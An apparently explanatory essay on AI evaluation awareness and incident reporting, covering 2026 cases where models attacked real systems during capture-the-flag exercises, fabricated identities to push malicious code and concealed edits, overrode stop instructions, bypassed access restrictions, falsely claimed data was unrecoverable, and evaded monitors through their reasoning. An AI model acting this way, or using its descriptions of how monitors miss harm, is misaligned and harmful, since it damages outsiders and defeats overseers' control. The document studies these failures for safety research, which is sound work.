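OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) tests how the company's monitor for coding agents would handle a type of harm missing from its instructions. The researchers took severe cases that the monitor already recognised, removed the relevant category from its instructions, and ran it again. The monitor still gave 95% of the cases at least the second-highest severity rating seen in real use, but rated fewer than half as severe. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases rated severe, so they would probably have missed most of the others.

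## When models misjudge whether a situation is a test

A Pong agent cannot tell that it is in an experiment, but a language model often can, because tests tend to look different from ordinary use. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to reason that it is. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In 2026, several models attacked real computer systems that they had treated as part of an exercise.

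### Detecting a test, reasoning about it and acting on it

Williams and colleagues measured the evaluation awareness of GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- A separate copy of GPT-5.2, the detector, read the full record of a run and judged whether it came from a test or from real use.
- A monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.
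- Another monitor searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

| Source of the runs | Detector said "test" (%) | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
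| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.5 | 0 | 16.9 |
| AIME (public mathematics problems) | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations resemble real ones on all three measures, which is one advantage of forecasting from them.

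A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily think about being tested. The detector recognised nearly every AIME problem as a test, but GPT-5.2 metagamed on only 1.5% of them. Detection was also easier for the detector than for a model in the middle of a task, because the detector saw the whole record and the researchers asked it directly whether it was looking at a test.

Neither detection nor reasoning shows that a model changes its behaviour. Let a be the share of runs in which a model takes its situation for a test and acts on that judgement. If its failure rate is f₁ in those runs and f₀ in the rest, its overall failure rate is

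a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never fails when it does. If it acts on everything the detector can detect, it will treat about 99% of traditional tests and 5.4% of real use as tests. Its failure rate will then be 0.01% in the tests and about 0.95% in real use, which is 95 times as high. If the model acts only on suspicions that appear in its reasoning, it will treat 26.8% of the scheming tests and almost no real use as tests. The measured failure rate will then be 0.73% instead of 1%, a much smaller error. Both cases are possible when the detection rate is near 100%.

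Much of the evidence about behaviour is correlational. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1% of runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of runs where it said the scenario was a test. Believing it was being tested may have made the model less likely to blackmail, or something else about those runs may have affected both its belief and its behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested seemed to affect its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations, but a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted.

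Changing a single clue about whether the situation is real gives better evidence. Anthropic did this in 2026 with records of attacks its own models had carried out.

### Real systems mistaken for part of an exercise

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, described a fourth.

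All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them online. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target | How the run ended |
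|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine and read personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered the systems of a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | Time ran out |
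| Internal research model | Entered a company's systems after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised the company | It stopped on its own |

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

### Anthropic's first explanation and its revision

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. On this account, the models had largely followed the instructions for the exercise, and they arguably had good reason to think everything they could reach was simulated. The company also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real.

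By September, Anthropic had decided that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models said they believed. It now identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model is willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to hide what they did.

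Mythos 5 provides the clearest example of biased reasoning. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be an attack and not okay. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. When security scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the original had clearly said so about only 1%. Part of this gap may be because the researchers asked the copies directly and the copies had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access.

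Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did, which is harder to excuse because it had seen much more evidence by then that the internet was real. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was a private note (27% versus 13%).

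Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real, but when asked whether it had permission to enter the company's systems, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. A test that measured only whether the model could tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed this mistake.

### Which clues changed what the models did

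In its editing experiments, Anthropic changed the record shortly before a harmful step and had the model continue from there many times. The Mythos 5 figures in this table come from continuations that started when the model was about to commit to its plan.

| Model | Change to the record | Continued to act against the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45 |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | About 45 |
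| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0 by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69 |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a long-established business | 67 |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a direct message prohibiting access | 0 |

The added signs raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 said the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but they did not make it less likely to act. Only the plain statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of continuations. A model's statements about whether its situation is real can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

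Instructions also became less effective within a few steps. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it came right before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a short test that gives a model an instruction and checks its next action could greatly overstate how well the model will follow it over a long task.

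The research model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. However, when Anthropic gave the model an approved way to abandon an impossible task, it used that option every time, soon after its original target disappeared.

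The models' reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic's monitor checks records after the event for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims that everything was simulated led it to conclude that no harm was occurring. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Auto mode, the blocker in Claude Code, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

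### Why testing before release gave no warning

Anthropic says its audits before release did not warn it of misalignment this severe, though they had revealed milder versions of the same faults. Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials without permission.

The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise with both mixed signs of realism and a task that had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one, but there are far too many combinations of circumstances to test them all, and the company expects other gaps.

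The audits also gave Anthropic only weak evidence for choosing between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one partly on tasks designed to teach limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained the other without these tasks and penalised it for asking users unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

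Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on more of them averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model. The original tests had put the two versions in what now looks like the right order, but the gap was too small to persuade anyone.

Training in simulations may have contributed to the problem. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated, which it was. Anthropic suggests that models with a lot of experience in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But the behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, and the company has not found a definite cause.

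### Reconstructing the incidents

To compare more models, Anthropic had an automated auditor simulate similar situations. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution was outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. A second set of tasks, mostly ordinary programming and data work, tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox.

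| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag (%) | Tried to leave the sandbox (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |

Mythos 5 did far more harm than any other model in the first test, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did much less. Otherwise the tests agree poorly, with a rank correlation of 0 between the two columns. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, did less harm in the reconstruction than the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against relying on the detailed order, because the order depends on how the auditor works.

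The results also varied when Anthropic gave different models the records of the real incidents and let each take one step. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time from Mythos 5's decision point, but almost never from the research model's. A model may behave differently when continuing another model's work than in its own run, so neither result is a good estimate of what Opus 5 would do.

Anthropic doubts that the rates in the reconstruction apply elsewhere, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear limits arise in deployment. Also, in every run with severe harm, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.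 A language model had written some of the messages in the reconstruction, and they read that way.

How much this matters depends on whether the model does harm because of the belief or only uses it as an excuse. If the belief is the cause, f₀ in the earlier formula is zero, and the rate of harm in deployment is a × f₁. A model that mistook one real task in 10,000 for a simulation and then did harm half the time would do harm in one task in 20,000. The rate in the reconstruction would greatly overestimate the rate in deployment, and telling the model clearly what is real would prevent much of the harm.

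If the belief is an excuse, a model determined to finish its task may find a similar excuse in a real setting. The reconstruction would then be a better guide to deployment. The editing experiments offer some support for both views, since Mythos 5 ignored strong hints that a system was real but heeded a plain statement.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38% of runs. The company suspects reward hacking learned in training is the main reason some models are more willing than others to cross boundaries.

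Anthropic says that building alignment tests representative of behaviour in deployment is an open research problem. It is adding tests that run for thousands of steps or involve several agents. It expects the work to become harder, because more capable models may recognise tests more often or act in ways too sophisticated for a simulation to reproduce.

### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour on 28 July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

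Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

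Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This resembles the combination that Anthropic had failed to test. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the task's apparent impossibility can't fully explain the rule-breaking.

Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 21% of its runs for AISI and caused severe harm in 82% of its runs in Anthropic's reconstruction. Anthropic's first search found attacks on real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, though those runs covered many exercises and models. The three figures use different definitions, and AISI's runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Even so, the figures differ so much that it would be unwise to treat any of them as the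 model's general rate of misbehaviour.

Anthropic built the reconstruction behind the Mythos 5 result after the incidents and modelled part of it on AISI's case. The result therefore isn't a successful forecast either, and the reconstruction's predictive validity is still unknown.

At first, AISI could not say how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional exercise. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on simulated versions of the challenge. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies, though they were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

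These findings favour the view that a model's belief that it is in a test is partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the reasoning mentioned a simulation in every severely harmful run, so evaluators who dismissed such runs would have missed all of them.

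XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. An improvement from training should carry over to deployment, while one that depends on recognising a test should mostly disappear there.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR has separately published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the company's internal risk report, so it isn't an independent check of what happened in the incidents.

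Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

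## What incident reports show about failures nobody listed

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed the attacks that their models carried out during cybersecurity tests. Most known failures of deployed AI became public in other ways, often because a user posted about one and a journalist reported on it. These incident reports are the main evidence about harms that no test designer had listed, but they are far from a random sample of what goes wrong.

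### How an incident gets into the record

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. By mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828. Most entries are based on news stories, but some come from the organisation affected. In Incident 1828, for example, the research group Epoch AI reported that agents run by a safety-testing firm had tried to exploit its website.

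The OECD's incident monitor automatically gathers and classifies news stories. In September 2026 it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, nearly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. One reason is that it includes hazards, which need not have harmed anyone, such as a Chinese minister's warning about AI and national security. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that only some definitions of an incident include potential harm, and that there is no agreement on what counts as a near miss.

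Some laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The term mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers to evade control. Neither law would probably require a report about an agent that deletes someone's email. California also keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so its law will add little detail to the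 public record.

### Why the counts give no failure rate

Incident databases record only some failures and don't count uses, so they can't show how often AI systems fail. According to Globaia, which cites Stanford's AI Index, the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. But people also used AI far more in 2025, and journalists wrote more about it. On the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether a typical system has become safer.

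Some incident counts can't be converted into failure rates. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts. The ratio is about 0.4%, but people had chosen to share these transcripts on X, and people are more likely to share a conversation when something strange happens in it.

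Editors also shape the record. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted a search of older local news. The same batch has 27 records of scams and impersonation and only 11 in the category for AI agents and cybersecurity. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the database's records, labels 51% of them as intentional harm. Much of the record therefore concerns people misusing AI, while most toy environments test an agent's own mistakes.

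*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents and separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or company disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
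| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

Real harm appears in 38% of the records, but this share would fall if researchers published more demonstrations, even if agent safety didn't change.

Comparisons between kinds of system have the same weakness. Among records where a generative AI system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy makes agents several times as dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records were vulnerability disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that every group had the same mix of disclosure types, the shares involving real harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. These adjusted figures are also rough, because few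 assistant records involve attacks or accidents.

Ranking companies by their recorded incidents would be no better, because a company that publishes its faults promptly will have more records than one that hides them. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their catalogue this way.

### Gridworld failures in deployed systems

Incident reports are more useful for checking which kinds of failure occur. The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues are a good place to start because they date from 2017, before most of the systems in the incident databases existed. If the failures the gridworlds test for have since appeared in products, the designers had some foresight.

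Side effects in toy environments have a fairly close counterpart in deployment. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells tools for managing AI risk, describes an Australian man who asked an agent to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel other members' places. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, which it could not undo, and moved its user up. Like the agent that pushed a box into a corner in the side-effects grid, it reached its goal through a permanent change that nobody had asked for. The match is looser if what matters is another person's loss, because the grid contains no other people. A penalty on irreversible changes would have stopped the gym agent only if its designers had included other members' bookings among the things to preserve.

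Many incidents could be failures in unfamiliar conditions. Atherton lists a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass, and a driverless taxi that entered a flooded road in Texas and was swept into a waterway. The taxi failed much like the gridworld agent that ran into lava after its bridge had moved. But glass bus shelters are common in cities, and outsiders don't know what either system encountered in training. The prediction that systems will fail in unfamiliar conditions is hard to prove wrong, because almost any mistake can be taken as evidence that the system was not well prepared for the situation.

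Gaming the score is harder to confirm in a product than in a gridworld, where researchers can compare the visible reward with the hidden one. Users of a product can see odd behaviour but not the reward the model received in training, so an incident report can describe the behaviour without establishing its cause. One plausible case of gaming the score is ChatGPT's calculator hacking, in which a model passed off arithmetic as a web search.

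The clearest results on resisting interruption come from laboratories. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes a study of 13 models in more than 100,000 trials, in which Grok 4 resisted shutdown 97% of the time and some models sabotaged the shutdown script. Those trials show what models can do in a situation that researchers built, but they are not evidence that a user's model has resisted shutdown. The best-known possible example of resisting interruption in ordinary use is an agent that kept deleting email after its owner told it to stop.

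### An instruction lost in a crowded inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small computer in her home. In posts from February 2026 that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began deleting messages anyway. A screenshot shows that Yue asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. It also shows her telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes, while it ran commands to clear out everything old. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed its processes.

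Yue blamed context compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long task nears the limit, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction. She had tried the same procedure on a small "toy inbox", where it had worked for weeks, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

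Yue's trial was a toy test of a system she planned to deploy, and it failed to predict what happened. The small inbox apparently never filled the agent's context, so the step that caused the failure never ran. More trials would not have helped, because even a thousand clean runs would have shown only that failures are rare with small inboxes.

The case is a weak example of an agent resisting interruption. The agent carried on despite clear orders, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes such incidents as involving resistance to shutdown. But Yue's agent showed no sign of trying to prevent her from stopping it, unlike the gridworld agent that learned to disable its off-switch, and killing its processes stopped it. The agent may have ignored her messages, or the software may not have passed them on in time.

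Even the amount of damage is unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds of emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The database created that record in June, four months after the event, based on a single news report.

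### Tests that came after the incident

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* covers 40 benchmarks published up to March 2026, none of which tested whether compaction removes safety instructions. Seven covered risks to an agent's memory, but the six devoted to that subject all involved hostile or corrupted material, whereas Yue's case involved no attack.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of other work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in their context. After the context was compacted into a summary, the models broke it in 30% of runs on average, with individual models ranging from 0 to 59%. In a sample of 81 compacted runs, models broke the rule in 40% of the runs where the summary omitted it and in none where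 the summary kept it.

The failure also depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs after reading its own summary and 53% after reading one by a DeepSeek model. A safety score for GLM-5.1 alone would therefore be weak evidence about the safety of a product that uses another model to write its summaries.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's inbox. In each of 100 sessions, they told an agent to suggest deletions but not to act, let it work until its context exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compacted the context, and sent a message such as "continue".

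| | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. This supports Yue's explanation, though it can't prove what happened on her computer. Repeating the instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

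Ordinary benchmarks would probably have missed the fault even with compaction switched on. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing compaction barely changed the task scores of models with large context windows. But in records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Task scores may not reflect this loss, because an agent that has forgotten only its prohibitions can still finish the task.

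A single incident was enough to identify a kind of failure that researchers could reproduce and measure. How often it happens in use is still unknown. Chen and Wang's team both found 30%, but they used different models and tasks, so the agreement is probably a coincidence. Both figures also apply only to sessions where compaction happens while a prohibition matters, and nobody has published how common such sessions are.

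### A deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business that organises events for software founders, was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to the news story in AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025). SFist (2025) adds that the agent was also told to show every proposed change before making it. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nothing should have changed.

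The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, which supports the second explanation. The agent also said it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its actions is poor evidence of what caused them.

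Researchers had listed this failure beforehand, at least in general terms, unlike the loss of Yue's instruction. ToolEmu, the earlier benchmark with simulated tools, tests for harmful mistakes in tool use, including deleting data as a by-product of a legitimate task. The side-effects grid is also loosely related to this failure.

Such a test is less likely to capture the false statement about recovery, which could have made a temporary loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. As with the Cruise taxi, a test that stops at the first harmful event would not measure what happened next.

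The other is how the databases were arranged. The agent was doing development work, yet it could change the data that the live product relied on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development data from live data, LatestLY reports. A sandbox benchmark tests a model with the permissions that researchers chose, so it can't show that a particular company has given its agent too many.

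A later test shows how the choice of forbidden states affects which tasks look safe. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran an agent 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. Fixed rules determined when a run became a violation, mostly by combining how sensitive the data was, how powerful the tools were and whether the agent's actions were reversible.

| Type of task | Runs that ended in a violation |
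|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100% |
| Handling data | 80% |
| System administration | 4% |
| Debugging code | 3% |

Debugging code came out safest, with a 3% violation rate. Replit's agent did its damage during programming work, but one incident doesn't contradict that rate. However, the rules were designed largely around data leaks, and agents that write to outsiders have more chances to leak data than agents that fix code. Rules designed around data destruction might have ranked the tasks differently.

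### Comparing a whole catalogue with a benchmark

Two famous cases can't show how much tests miss in general. Kumar and colleagues compared tests with incidents more systematically by coding a benchmark, InjecAgent, in the same way as their incidents. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might need with each of 62 attacks, making 1,054 test cases.

Every one of those cases is a prompt injection, which requires an attacker. In the catalogue, 92 of the 487 records (19%), including Lemkin's, involve no attacker, but they make up 47% of the records with real harm. InjecAgent also covers only three of the catalogue's 12 types of target, such as coding agents and web browsers.

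This gap is less damning than it sounds, because InjecAgent was designed to test only one kind of attack. Other benchmarks cover some of the gap with tests that don't need an attacker. Of the 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, eight put agents under pressure from the task or its incentives, and six test for harmful tendencies in the agent itself. Kumar and colleagues compared the catalogue with only one benchmark, but a fair measure of coverage would compare it with all 40 together.

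Other researchers want to build tests from incidents. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, argues that lists derived from regulations or theory may miss the ways deployed systems fail, and uses incidents alongside expert advice to design an evaluation. Such a test should cover known failures better, but it will overrepresent visible and newsworthy harms, because those are more likely to be recorded. For example, a chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to a million people may never produce a news story.

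### Hindsight and prevented failures

Matches between incidents and earlier tests are easy to find in hindsight, and the result depends heavily on how you describe the failure. Yue's agent took an irreversible action without permission, which researchers had listed as a failure well before 2026. It also lost a safety instruction during compaction, which none of the 40 benchmarks covered. The first description is broader and makes the tests look more predictive, but OpenClaw's developers could not have learned from it what to fix.

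Incident reports are also biased in the opposite direction, because they leave out dangers that developers found in testing and removed. Kumar and colleagues note that successful safeguards seldom make the news, and the sources for 390 of their 487 records don't mention how any safeguard performed.

When developers use a benchmark to prevent failures, the incident record could greatly understate the benchmark's coverage of real failure types. Suppose deployed agents are prone to 20 kinds of failure, a benchmark includes ten of them, and developers use it to prevent eight of those ten. The incident record will then contain two kinds that the benchmark included and ten that it did not, so the benchmark's coverage will appear to be 17% when it is actually 50%. Replit's separation of databases may have the same effect. If it works, similar deletions will stop appearing in the company's record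 even if its agent is as error-prone as before.

Researchers could reduce the first bias by writing down a benchmark's failure types, with rules for what counts as a match, before the incidents happen. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they finalised their list of misbehaviour before checking real ChatGPT conversations. Reducing the second bias would require records of near misses, such as harmful commands that a blocker stopped. Companies have many of these in their logs but little obligation to share them. AI Pulse Daily Brief (2026) describes one researcher's argument that the reporting duties taking effect in 2026 are too narrow to cover most failures, including near misses that could reveal a weak safeguard early.

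## When people disagree about what counts as harm

One near miss became public in October 2026. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model indicated that it might have information about a case, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The police had not received the tip, but later found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

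Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Two days later, the company published an account of this and similar cases and described their real-world impact as minimal. The Business Times reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

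Both could be right, because Anthropic was describing what the tip had led to and the police were objecting to how the company had handled it. But a test has to score such an event, and the score depends on whether the test is meant to measure the outcome or how the company handled it.

### The October disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories:

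- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which belonged to a university.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In one case, it queried a state agency's database without paying.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used for fetching web pages.

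Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but named few of the organisations affected, partly at their request. It described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task.

Most of the cases came from the transcript review that Anthropic began after the cybersecurity incidents in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The disclosure is therefore evidence about the kinds of failure but not their rate. Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case it described, though it already knew about those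 cases. The company has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tools work reliably.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. In September, it judged the severity of those incidents largely by the models' conduct, noting for example that the models had never tried to coordinate with other agents. Conduct helps show how dangerous a model might become, but a police department also has to consider how much time false tips waste and whether bereaved families can trust the website.

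### Unlisted, disputed and denied harms

A test can miss a harm because nobody listed it. For example, nobody had listed the loss of an instruction when software summarises a conversation, which happened to Summer Yue's email agent. Researchers can add such a harm to the list once they know about it.

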